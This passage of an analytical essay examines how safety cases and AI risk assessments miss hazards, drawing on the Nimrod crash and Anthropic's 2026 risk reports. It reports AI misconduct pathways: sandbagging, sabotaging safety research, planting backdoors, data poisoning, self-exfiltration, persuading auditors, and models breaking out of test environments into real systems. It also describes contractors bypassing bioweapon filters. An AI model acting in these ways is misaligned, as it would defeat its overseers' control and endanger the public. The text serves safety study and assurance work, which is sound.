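H73 was therefore a listed hazard that people wrongly closed. The coding agent's safety case could fail in the same way. If the risk from hidden instructions is 1% rather than 0.1%, the four rows add up to 1.3% and the agent is too dangerous, even if no hazards are missing from the list. Reviewers can catch this kind of error, unlike an omission, by challenging each row.

The safety case also had omissions, as the engineers had listed the hazard but apparently not the whole pathway. The review concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling, through a system that British Aerospace had made permanent in about 1989. It held that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk from this system as well as from the duct. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave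 (2017) added that the safety case had not addressed the lack of fire suppression in the compartment.

According to the review, many of the people involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a box-ticking exercise. This fits Leveson's account of authors who already know what they want to conclude. But it also means that the safety case did not create their confidence in the aircraft, and that the ministry would probably have kept flying the Nimrod without one.

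The reviewers, too, came to believe the Nimrod was safe without reading a persuasive argument for it. The review found that BAE Systems misleadingly gave the impression at meetings in 2004 that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ signed off on the safety case without reading any of the company's reports. A careful reader of those reports could have seen that hazard H73 was still open. The Nimrod example is good evidence that a document can reassure people who have not examined it, but weak evidence that one-sided arguments mislead careful readers.

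Haddon-Cave found the same faults in other military safety cases. He called them "self-fulfilling prophesies" because they argued that the equipment was safe when they should have examined why it might not be. They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the right process, but seldom whether the contents were any good. The outside consultants who wrote the safety cases often had little practical knowledge of the aircraft, and the engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in drawing up its safety case.

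Haddon-Cave also commended a list of common traps by Tim Kelly, a University of York safety researcher. One trap is to put the claim "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" in a diagram and refer the reader to a hazard log, where the position is much less clear. In the Nimrod's case, the log would have contradicted the claim. The claim also covers only identified hazards, so it can be true even when the list omits the worst hazard.

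### The case for writing the argument down

Some critics cite the Nimrod as evidence against safety cases in general. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. But Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" in his 2017 speech, while warning that they can become a "comfort blanket". His review recommended that the ministry keep them, write them in-house, make them much shorter and give front-line crews and maintainers a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" to remind people that their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.

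The main argument for safety cases is that people will reach a judgment about safety with or without one, and a written judgment gives others something to criticize. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, describe the finished case as an "instrument for wider challenge". The Nimrod safety case did not prevent the crew's deaths, but it later allowed Haddon-Cave to identify the fatal hazard by its number, establish who had left it open and find out how it came to be "Tolerable". He would have had no such record if the ministry had relied on a general feeling that the aircraft was sound.

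A written case can also make the question of completeness explicit. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's current manual on safety cases for aircraft, gives an example in which the author claims that flying orders deal with the hazards. It points out that this claim assumes someone has identified all credible hazards, and that the author must justify the assumption elsewhere in the safety case. For the coding agent, the author would have to add a claim that *u* is small, with evidence that a reviewer could reject. That evidence could still be weak, and an author can defend almost any list by deciding that whatever it omits was not "credible".

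People who write safety cases also object to the charge of bias. White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, accepts that authors set out to argue that a system is safe, and doubts that anyone would begin without expecting to succeed, but argues that they can only make claims their evidence supports. This is a sound defence against false claims about the listed hazards, but a weaker one against omissions, since every claim can have good evidence even when the safety case leaves out a hazard that nobody asked about.

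Another contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* pointed out that some systems with badly flawed safety arguments turn out to be safe. A flawed argument does not justify its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Flaws in published safety cases are therefore not enough to establish that their authors underestimated the risk.

The defence is strongest against the proposal to do without written arguments, but it does little to weaken the fourth premise. A safety case can improve on unstructured judgment and still make readers more confident than the same facts and test results would if presented without an argument for safety.

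### The dispute over AI safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, has also objected that writing safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects" on researchers because they would be arguing that a model is safe. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues respond that developers are supposed to use a safety case to collect evidence about risk throughout a system's development. They think Greenblatt has rediscovered an old criticism of bad safety cases, which applies to much current AI work but not to the method itself.

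Their answer deals with when developers collect evidence, but not with what the developers hope to show. Starting early does help. If the coding agent's owners find a serious hazard at the design stage, they can remove the feature that causes it, such as web access. If they find it a week before release, it means a delay, which gives them a strong motive to decide that the hazard isn't serious. But a team that works on its safety case from the first day is still explaining why its system is safe, so the mechanism Koehler describes could affect it just as much.

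Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the objections to safety cases and accepted that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They dismissed some other objections for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. But AI safety cases mostly do come after development, as Feakins and colleagues (Habli among them) complain, so that criticism may be fair for AI models even though it is unfair for aircraft.

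Feakins and colleagues also found an AI safety case template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two. The missing argument would have to state that the tests cover every important kind of attack. A reviewer who never sees that statement is less likely to question it, which weakens the main defence of safety cases.

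Some critics also fear that developers will stop looking for hazards once a safety case succeeds. Feakins and colleagues quote a paper by Bowen and others, who infer from British military standards that a developer needs only one compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues consider this a misreading, since the military keeps re-evaluating equipment until withdrawing it from service. Continued evaluation is especially important for finding missing hazards, because operation often reveals ones that the authors did not think of, as it did with early rockets. An AI developer that treats approval as the end of the process loses the chance to find these hazards.

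### Experiments on safety cases

Very little of this evidence comes from people working with actual safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) holds that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. It reports an experiment on whether the notation authors use affects how they structure the argument. Notation could also affect readers, since Haddon-Cave and Kelly both warn that elaborate diagrams make people overconfident. But the experiment examined how arguments were structured, not how confident anyone was in them.

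No published experiment appears to have measured how confident people are after reading a safety case from which a known hazard was deliberately removed. To run one, researchers could take a system with a well-documented accident record, such as a retired aircraft, and disguise it so that reviewers did not recognise it. They could then delete a hazard that had caused several accidents and give each experienced reviewer either a full safety case built from the remaining material, the same hazards and test results without any argument, or only a description of the system. Each reviewer would estimate the chance of a serious accident, and the researchers could compare the estimates with the record.

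The second premise predicts that reviewers who saw the shortened list would give estimates that are too low, with or without an accompanying argument. The fourth predicts that reviewers who saw the full safety case would give the lowest estimates. If these two groups gave the same estimates, the argument for safety would have added nothing to the effect of the omission. If reviewers who saw only a description gave the estimates furthest from the record, defenders of safety cases would have the evidence they currently lack that safety cases help.

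## Omissions in Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In August, it said the February rating should have been "low". The February assessment had overlooked about 50,000 contractors who could use the models with the biological-weapons filters switched off. This is probably the clearest published case of an omission changing an AI risk rating.

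### Contractors outside the filters

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks" and rates each one.

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Models automate research and speed up technology dangerously | Very low |
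| People with limited resources use a model to obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups use a model to create a new type of weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The omission concerned the third threat. Anthropic listed the safeguards on its more capable models, starting with classifiers, which are automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. It paid outsiders to find ways past the filters, searched for widely available tricks that defeat them, protected the models against theft, and manually vetted any user it exempted from the filters.

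According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors there talk to models and rate the answers, which developers then use in training. A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious exchanges. The contractors produced around 133 million exchanges in those eleven months, and most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with screening too weak to stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

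In the August report, Anthropic wrote that the February one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The February report had a whole section on biological weapons, but it left out one pathway to that hazard, through a group of people whom the main safeguard did not reach.

More evidence of the kind Anthropic had collected would not have exposed the gap. Paying outsiders to attack a filter tests whether they can get past it while it is running. Vetting exempted users covers only the people Anthropic chose to exempt, and Anthropic had exempted the contractors by accident. If twice as many outsiders had tried and failed to get past the filter, the February rating would have looked better supported, but the contractors would still have had unfiltered access.

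### The search for misuse

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything that contractors and other users of the platforms had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, The Next Web reports. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, leaving 62. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered material with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

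The evidence is better for the 62 transcripts than for the red-teaming ones. All 378 of those may well be innocent, but even if the 30 were a random sample of them and all were harmless, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been concerning, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also acknowledged in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That role would also have given the attacker a good excuse for asking about weapons.

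Anthropic had reason to raise its February rating even though it found no harm. The absence of harm doesn't show that the risk was as small as Anthropic had thought, and the discovery was also evidence about the rest of its safeguards. The company wrote that it now sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

That inference is sound, and an invented example shows how strong it can be. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's safeguards are poor, and that otherwise they are good. Checking a neglected part of the company's systems will turn up a serious gap 40% of the time if the safeguards are poor and 5% of the time if they are good. The outsider therefore expects the first check to find a gap with 12% probability. If it does, the probability that the safeguards are poor rises to 67%, and the chance that the next check finds another gap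 rises to 28%, even if the company repairs the first one.

The contractor platforms had another gap. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. They had used the key to access models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

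### The eight pathways and Claim 7

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an explicit argument that a hazard list is complete enough. The argument appears in the section on misalignment, meaning reasoning or behaviour by a model that a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could help bring about a catastrophe:

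1. The model holds back effort across safety research in general, which researchers call sandbagging.
2. It undermines particular pieces of safety research.
3. It hides back doors in code for later misaligned models to use.
4. It poisons the data that will train later models.
5. It copies itself to outside computers and runs there on its own.
6. It keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the developer's systems.
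7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Anthropic then splits the expected harm into three parts:

total harm = harm by the eight pathways + harm by other pathways + harm from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose.

The first two parts concern misalignment that arises on its own. The second corresponds to *u* in the coding-agent case, but Anthropic, unlike the coding agent's owners, explicitly states that this part is low. It does so in Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", where threat modelling means working out in advance how harm could occur.

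In outline, Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that the eight pathways are the ones it could identify, and that it has a good case against each. A published objection is that this amounts to having tried hard to think of pathways. The longer capable people search without finding a ninth pathway, the less likely they are to have missed an obvious one. But people who have tried hard often judge the result poorly, as the warfarin teams did.

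The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7 in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He considers the list useful and necessary, but doesn't accept that ruling out eight pathways rules out everything else. He also notices that Anthropic relies on Claim 7 to argue that it could contain irreversible harm. Anthropic cites the claim as its reason for considering only a model that copies itself out of the company and a model that runs unauthorised inside it. A missing pathway could therefore undermine Anthropic's estimates of harm from both listed and unlisted pathways.

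Anthropic gives Claim 7 about two pages and the six claims before it, which mostly concern the models and the listed pathways, about 36. It also lists four limitations of its analysis: models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be worse and harder to find than expected. All four concern the models rather than the possibility that the list of pathways is incomplete.

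Some claims about the models could help support Claim 7. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the checks on their behaviour. If that is true, a model would struggle with any pathway that requires secrecy, whether or not Anthropic has listed it. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is very unlikely to exist undetected. A model without misaligned aims would not cause this kind of harm by any pathway.

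Claim 3 provides less support than it appears to because of how Anthropic defines its terms. In Mowshowitz's summary of the definitions, misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the priority pathways. Evidence that severe misalignment is unlikely may therefore not cover misalignment that would cause harm in other ways. More generally, Mowshowitz worries that the definitions encourage readers to treat the chosen threats as the only ones that matter.

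The definition of the threat also changed between the two reports. In February, Anthropic included harm from models that "make more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The August section covers only misalignment, which excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks this exclusion matters because of an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He regards most of the harm there as incidental to what the models were trying to do. Anthropic had already identified mistakes as a hazard in February, but a reader who sees only the August rating could easily assume that it covers them.

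### What a stronger argument for Claim 7 would need

Mowshowitz argues that a list of eight threats and eight answers is good evidence about other threats only if the eight are a "held out test set". In machine learning, this is data that developers keep out of training so that they can test a model on new cases. The safety equivalent would be to design general defences first, then test them on threats the designers had not considered. Anthropic designed at least some of its checks with the eight threats in mind, so success against those is weak evidence of how well the checks would work against a ninth.

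Even if a separate team picked eight pathways at random from everything that could go wrong, and the defences stopped all eight, the result would establish little. Defences that stop only 69% of pathways would pass this test about 5% of the time, so an assessor could not confidently rule out a failure rate of nearly a third. To show with 95% confidence that the defences stop at least 95% of pathways, the team would have to test 59 random pathways and find that the defences stopped every one.

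Anthropic could also ask a second team to list pathways without seeing the first list, then use capture-recapture to estimate the total number of pathways from the overlap. If the second team listed ten pathways and six of them matched Anthropic's eight, the estimated total would be about 13, and the two lists would contain 12 of them. If only three matched, the estimated total would be about 27, with about 12 on neither list. Estimates from such small numbers are rough, and two teams of AI researchers would probably share some blind spots. Still, a low overlap would be a strong reason to doubt Claim 7, and Anthropic could publish the result.

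A third test is for a developer to check whether the list it was using at the time included the pathway behind each serious surprise of the previous year. The February assessment of weapons risk fails this test because it left out the pathway involving the contractors. The list of misalignment pathways has hardly changed. It had nine entries in October 2025 and eight in February 2026, and the August report has the same eight in slightly different words, although the models had become much more capable by then. A list might stay the same because it is complete, or because nobody has tried hard to extend it.

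Finally, the argument needs numbers, or at least a defined scale. The coding agent's owners set a numerical limit, so an assessor could work out how much unlisted risk would change the decision. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" are strictly defined. Without strict definitions, nobody can tell whether "low" is twice as high as "very low" or a hundred times as high, or how much harm through other pathways would change a rating.

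### The misalignment rating

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, from "very low but not negligible" in February to "low" in August. The filter gap led Anthropic to revise the February rating for weapons, but for misalignment the company cited "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", as The Next Web quotes it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) distinguishes the two changes and notes that neither rating rose above "low".

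Some of those incidents involved Anthropic's own models. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic had started looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. A partner company had built the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

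Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched for such incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. This search omitted a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, and discovered a fourth incident in it. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

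The fourth incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's February analysis of sabotage focused on that model, so the company had published a rating for the threat without knowing of the incident. As with the filters, people had relied on a barrier without checking that it was in place everywhere. But the incidents are weaker evidence of a deficient list than the filter gap is. They were not catastrophes, and a model that attacks a system it believes is simulated may not be misaligned.

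Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to reflect uncertainty, though it maintained that its arguments "likely still support" the old one. According to a review of the draft written by Claude, senior people at the company disagreed about whether to raise it. Anthropic was right in principle to let surprises raise its estimate by more than the listed pathways would justify, whether or not the old rating was justified. An assessor who neglected omissions would only have added up the listed risks.

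Mowshowitz thinks the overall risk rating of "very low" was never justified, because Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk must be at least "low". If Anthropic uses these words loosely, the ratings are too vague for a reader to tell how much it allowed for uncertainty.

### METR's reviews

Outside reviewers had several chances to question the list of pathways. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) argued that the sabotage risk from the company's models was very low. METR grades the main claims in these assessments on whether Anthropic gives enough information, whether the reasoning is rigorous and properly calibrated, and whether METR agrees.

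METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) graded the claim that low risk from each of nine pathways means low sabotage risk overall. METR agreed with the claim and found both the information and the rigour sufficient. It thought that other conclusions, about misbehaviour and monitoring, "may be overconfident" because they were drawn from Anthropic's argument that its model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The report improved during the review process: an earlier version of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant. METR also asked Anthropic to identify which evidence would have changed Anthropic's conclusion if the results had been different.

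METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, again accepted the step from individual pathways to low overall risk. This time there were eight pathways, without the earlier list's "Leaks that Sabotage the AI Developer". This unplanned comparison resembles the pruned fault tree, because the reviewers gave the shorter list the same grades as the longer one. The same grades may be justified, since METR had judged in October that the leaks pathway contributed little risk, and Anthropic may have folded it into other pathways. Still, the identical grades suggest that the grading is not very sensitive to what a list contains.

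METR was more critical of other parts of the March report. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it found significant problems with the rigour behind that conclusion and was unsure whether the model could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It had noticed some minor misbehaviour that those tests missed, and inferred that there might be more. Five months later, Anthropic drew a similar inference from the filter gap.

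METR did find that Anthropic had omitted one of the assumptions that must hold for the assessment to apply to later models: that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. Without that assumption, the case against sabotage at other developers would be much weaker. So METR found a missing assumption about a pathway on the list but accepted the list itself.

METR also said its confidence rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable evidence, but an early version of the model had broken into a real system during testing in January, and nobody knew. The break-in doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but it shows that a lack of known incidents can reflect how hard people have looked for them.

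Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the August misalignment section a lighter review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A reviewer who has only the report can test each step of its argument and suggest further pathways, but will not find facts about the company's systems that the writers did not know, such as a setting that switches off a filter on a contractor platform.

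METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI. The disagreement is about how to judge a listed hazard, and it shows that reviewers with good access will challenge a company's reading of its own evidence. All of these reviews dealt with sabotage, misalignment or automated research, so METR did not examine the weapons safeguards, where the gap was.

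### Whether the list caused the confidence

The filter gap is good evidence for the first premise, that hazard lists in real documents omit hazards that matter. Anthropic judged that the February rating should have been higher. The gap is weaker evidence for the second premise, that assessors give omitted hazards too little weight. Anthropic revised the rating using information that the writers did not have, so the February rating may have been warranted at the time.

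The writers could have found the faulty setting by asking which users the filters did not cover, since it was in Anthropic's own systems and had been there for nine months. They should also have allowed for gaps of this kind even without knowing of any. The phrase "but not negligible" may have been such an allowance, but if so, it was too small by Anthropic's later judgment.

Showing that writing a list made Anthropic more confident is even harder. People at the company presumably believed that the filters covered everyone, and they would have believed it without a report, just as many people trusted the Nimrod before it had a safety case. To separate the effect of the list from that of the mistaken belief, researchers would need estimates from people at Anthropic who knew about the safeguards but had not worked on the report or read it, and no such estimates are public.

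The written report made it possible to trace the correction. Because Anthropic had published a rating, a date and a list of safeguards, it could say in August which rating was wrong and what the writers had failed to consider, and outsiders could compare the two documents. But this does not show that the report helped anyone find the gap, which stayed open for about two more months after the February report came out.

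Anthropic also chose to disclose its mistake, and The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A developer that has never published a rating has none to correct publicly, so counting published corrections would make more open companies look more careless.

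## How complete AI risk registers and red-team catalogues are

Anthropic argued that its list of pathways was complete enough, but risk registers and red-team catalogues seldom include such an argument, so assessors have to judge their completeness in other ways. Companies rarely publish their registers, so the best public evidence comes from frameworks, which are published classifications of AI risks that a company might consult when writing a register.

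### Coverage in the MIT AI Risk Repository

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks into a public database. They searched databases for documents in April 2024, used machine learning to rank the results by likely relevance, and stopped reading when they found nothing more of use. This search supplied 21 frameworks, citations and experts' suggestions supplied another 22, and the other 31 came from 122 documents that people recommended later.

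The researchers copied each risk as its framework presented it, so the same risk can appear many times under different names. They then sorted the entries into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, over-reliance and environmental harm, and revised these categories until every relevant entry fit into one.

The average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, or a third. The broadest covers 20 (83%), and the narrowest covers one. Only 7% of frameworks mention risks from interactions between AI systems. If a company merged five frameworks picked at random, there would be about a 70% chance that none of them mentioned these risks.

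These figures show that the frameworks are incomplete, but not that the gaps matter. Some frameworks cover only language models, and an assessment of biological weapons doesn't need to cover environmental harm. The repository also doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so readers can't tell from it what share of the total risk a framework covers.

In another respect, the figures overstate how complete the frameworks are. The 24 subdomains come from the 74 frameworks themselves, so the figures leave out any kind of risk that all 74 missed.

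Even a respected list can omit many risks. The researchers started from a 2022 classification of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and others, which had one of the most comprehensive sets of categories they found. Many entries did not fit it, most often those about security weaknesses, poor governance and failures of AI systems themselves, including systems that pursue their own goals. More than three quarters of the frameworks now in the repository discuss such failures of AI systems.

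The search for frameworks also had gaps. Slattery and colleagues knew of four key papers in advance, but because of a software bug, their first ranking placed one of them several thousand documents down the queue. They noticed only because they were looking for that paper, and a second ranking put it among the first two results. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the researchers did not add a 2023 British government paper on frontier AI until December 2025.

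The first release had about 18 entries per framework, and the nine frameworks added in December 2025 had about 22 each. New frameworks are therefore still contributing plenty of entries, but many may repeat earlier ones, so these counts are of little use for estimating how many kinds of risk remain unnamed. The number of new entries that fit none of the existing subdomains would be more useful.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use the subdomains as a checklist and demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. This would have helped the coding agent's owners, who forgot about over-reliance. But a register can have an entry for every subdomain and still miss important pathways. For example, weapons are on the checklist, and Anthropic had a section on them but still overlooked its contractors.

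### Named risks and a duty to look for others

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines a fixed list of risks with a duty to search for others. The code is voluntary, and developers can sign it as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Under the part reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must always assess four "systemic" risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

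They must also compile their own list of risks that the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In doing so, they must consider incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models. The code suggests 37 possible sources of risk, from an ability to evade oversight to the number of users, and describes them as "non-exhaustive".

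The code's duty to search for risks is limited. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Developers must set measurable tiers for the four named risks, but they may use looser criteria for risks they add themselves. The code also requires open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, but only as part of analysing each risk the developer has already identified. Testers might find a new kind of risk this way, but they are not required to look for one.

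The code's closest thing to an allowance for unlisted hazards is its rule on safety margins. When developers decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, they must leave a margin that reflects uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose earlier assessments had missed serious hazards would have good reason to leave a larger margin, but the code doesn't specify how much larger.

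OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers only the four named risks. Perhaps no other risk met the code's definition, or OpenAI may discuss others in unpublished documents it sends to regulators. The framework also treats the four unequally. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of them, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the fourth, manipulation. For weapons, it concentrates on biological and chemical threats, partly because researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information. A reader who only checks that all four categories are present will miss these differences.

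### Lists that copy each other

When several organisations list the same risks, their agreement suggests that little is missing only if they worked independently. OpenAI's description of cyber risk includes "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling", and the EU's code has the same words. OpenAI wrote its framework partly to satisfy the code, so the match is expected and is not a fault. But if an assessor applied capture-recapture to these two four-item lists, the estimated total would be 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, which would imply that no risks were missing.

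Other developers may end up with the same list in a similar way. METR (2025) published an example safety framework for a hypothetical developer, based primarily on the EU's code, which anyone may copy. In the MIT repository, several similar classifications from Weidinger and related work also count as separate frameworks.

Suppose any team working alone has a 50% chance of missing a certain hazard. The chance that five independent teams all miss it is about 3%. If four of the teams copy the fifth, the chance is still 50%, so their agreement adds no evidence that the list is complete.

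Comparing lists is more informative when they are based on different kinds of evidence. Two of the frameworks added to the repository in December 2025 came from records of real events, one from 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI and the other from 135 involving chatbots. These lists have a different weakness, which is that they omit harms that have not happened yet or that nobody reported. Agreement between them and a list that experts had drawn up from theory would be better evidence of completeness than agreement between two lists based on the EU's code.

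### Finding pathways from a map of who controls what

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the system in use instead of an existing list of what could go wrong. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, set out the method with John Thomas in a 2018 handbook. It has four stages:

1. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what, showing the commands that each person, team or program can give and the feedback it receives.
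3. For each command, they ask whether it could lead to a hazard if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it in the wrong circumstances, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. They work out why each of these failures might happen.

In the coding-agent case, one command is an engineer's approval of a change. In the third stage, the analysts would ask what happens if an engineer approves a change that should be rejected. In the fourth, they would look for reasons this might happen, such as months of good work having led the engineers to stop reading closely. The company's table omits this pathway, but the method gives analysts a specific reason to look for it. A system with 24 commands would generate 96 such questions.

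Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case. The sketch concerned an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to send the company's code to outsiders. Mylius took 18 hazards from an assumed threat model and analysed one in detail.

The analysis identified pathways that involve people and organisations as well as software. Staff might detect an attempted leak but delay shutting the agent down because the company is under commercial pressure and its security team lacks the authority to insist. The agent might persuade a human auditor that suspicious work is harmless. A bug might stop a command from clearing the agent's memory, and nobody would know if the system couldn't check that the memory had been cleared.

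Mylius concludes that a safety case that addressed these factors would provide more assurance. But the original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius doesn't count how many pathways it missed. There was also no second team that spent the same amount of time on the problem without STPA. The study therefore shows that STPA can generate plausible pathways, but not that it finds more than other methods do. Mylius also cites a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This result is encouraging, though the judgment that the incidents could have been prevented was made in hindsight.

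The method is better at finding missing pathways than missing hazards. Mylius started with a list of hazards, so the method would probably have missed any hazard that the threat model omitted. The results also depend on the diagram, as they did for the warfarin teams. Mylius's diagram covers the agent's use but not its development.

Mylius argues that a safety case built this way can give people confidence that it "has not missed any causal factors". That confidence could easily be excessive, because an assessor who sees 96 answered questions may think the list is nearly complete even if the diagram leaves out a whole group of users.

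### Known failures and remaining failures

The contents of a red-team catalogue depend on who searched, for how long and with what aim. Suppose two companies each have a catalogue of six failures, all now fixed. At the first, the testers worked for two days and found three failures each day. At the second, they worked for two months, found all six in the first week and then found nothing more. The catalogues may look identical, but the first company probably has many more failures left to find.

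The testers' aims affect a red-team catalogue as much as the time they have. Specialists who try to hijack the coding agent with hidden instructions have no reason to check whether it weakens tests and lets billing errors through. Paying them for each successful attack would also change the catalogue, because the quickest way to earn more would be to vary a trick that already worked.

A failure marked "fixed" in a red-team catalogue may be only partly fixed. If engineers block the exact wording of an attack, a paraphrase might still succeed, and the entry would be the same whether or not it did.

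An attack that failed may still succeed on another try, because a language model can respond differently each time it receives the same text. In the coding agent's trials, 1,994 of the 2,000 planted instructions failed. If each of those has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working per attempt, testers who try them all once more have an 86% chance of seeing at least one succeed.

A clean test record is also compatible with many failures in use. If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. The coding agent ran no destructive commands outside its sandbox in 5,000 trial tasks, so its true rate could be as high as about 0.06% per task. At that rate, it would run about 30 such commands a year if it performed 50,000 tasks.

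### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate failures that are too rare to show up in testing. The method measures each query's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, not only whether it does. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

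They found that these probabilities rise in a regular way. If *p*(*n*) is the success probability of the worst query among *n*, then approximately

−log *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous test queries. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore shrinks −log *p* by the same proportion.

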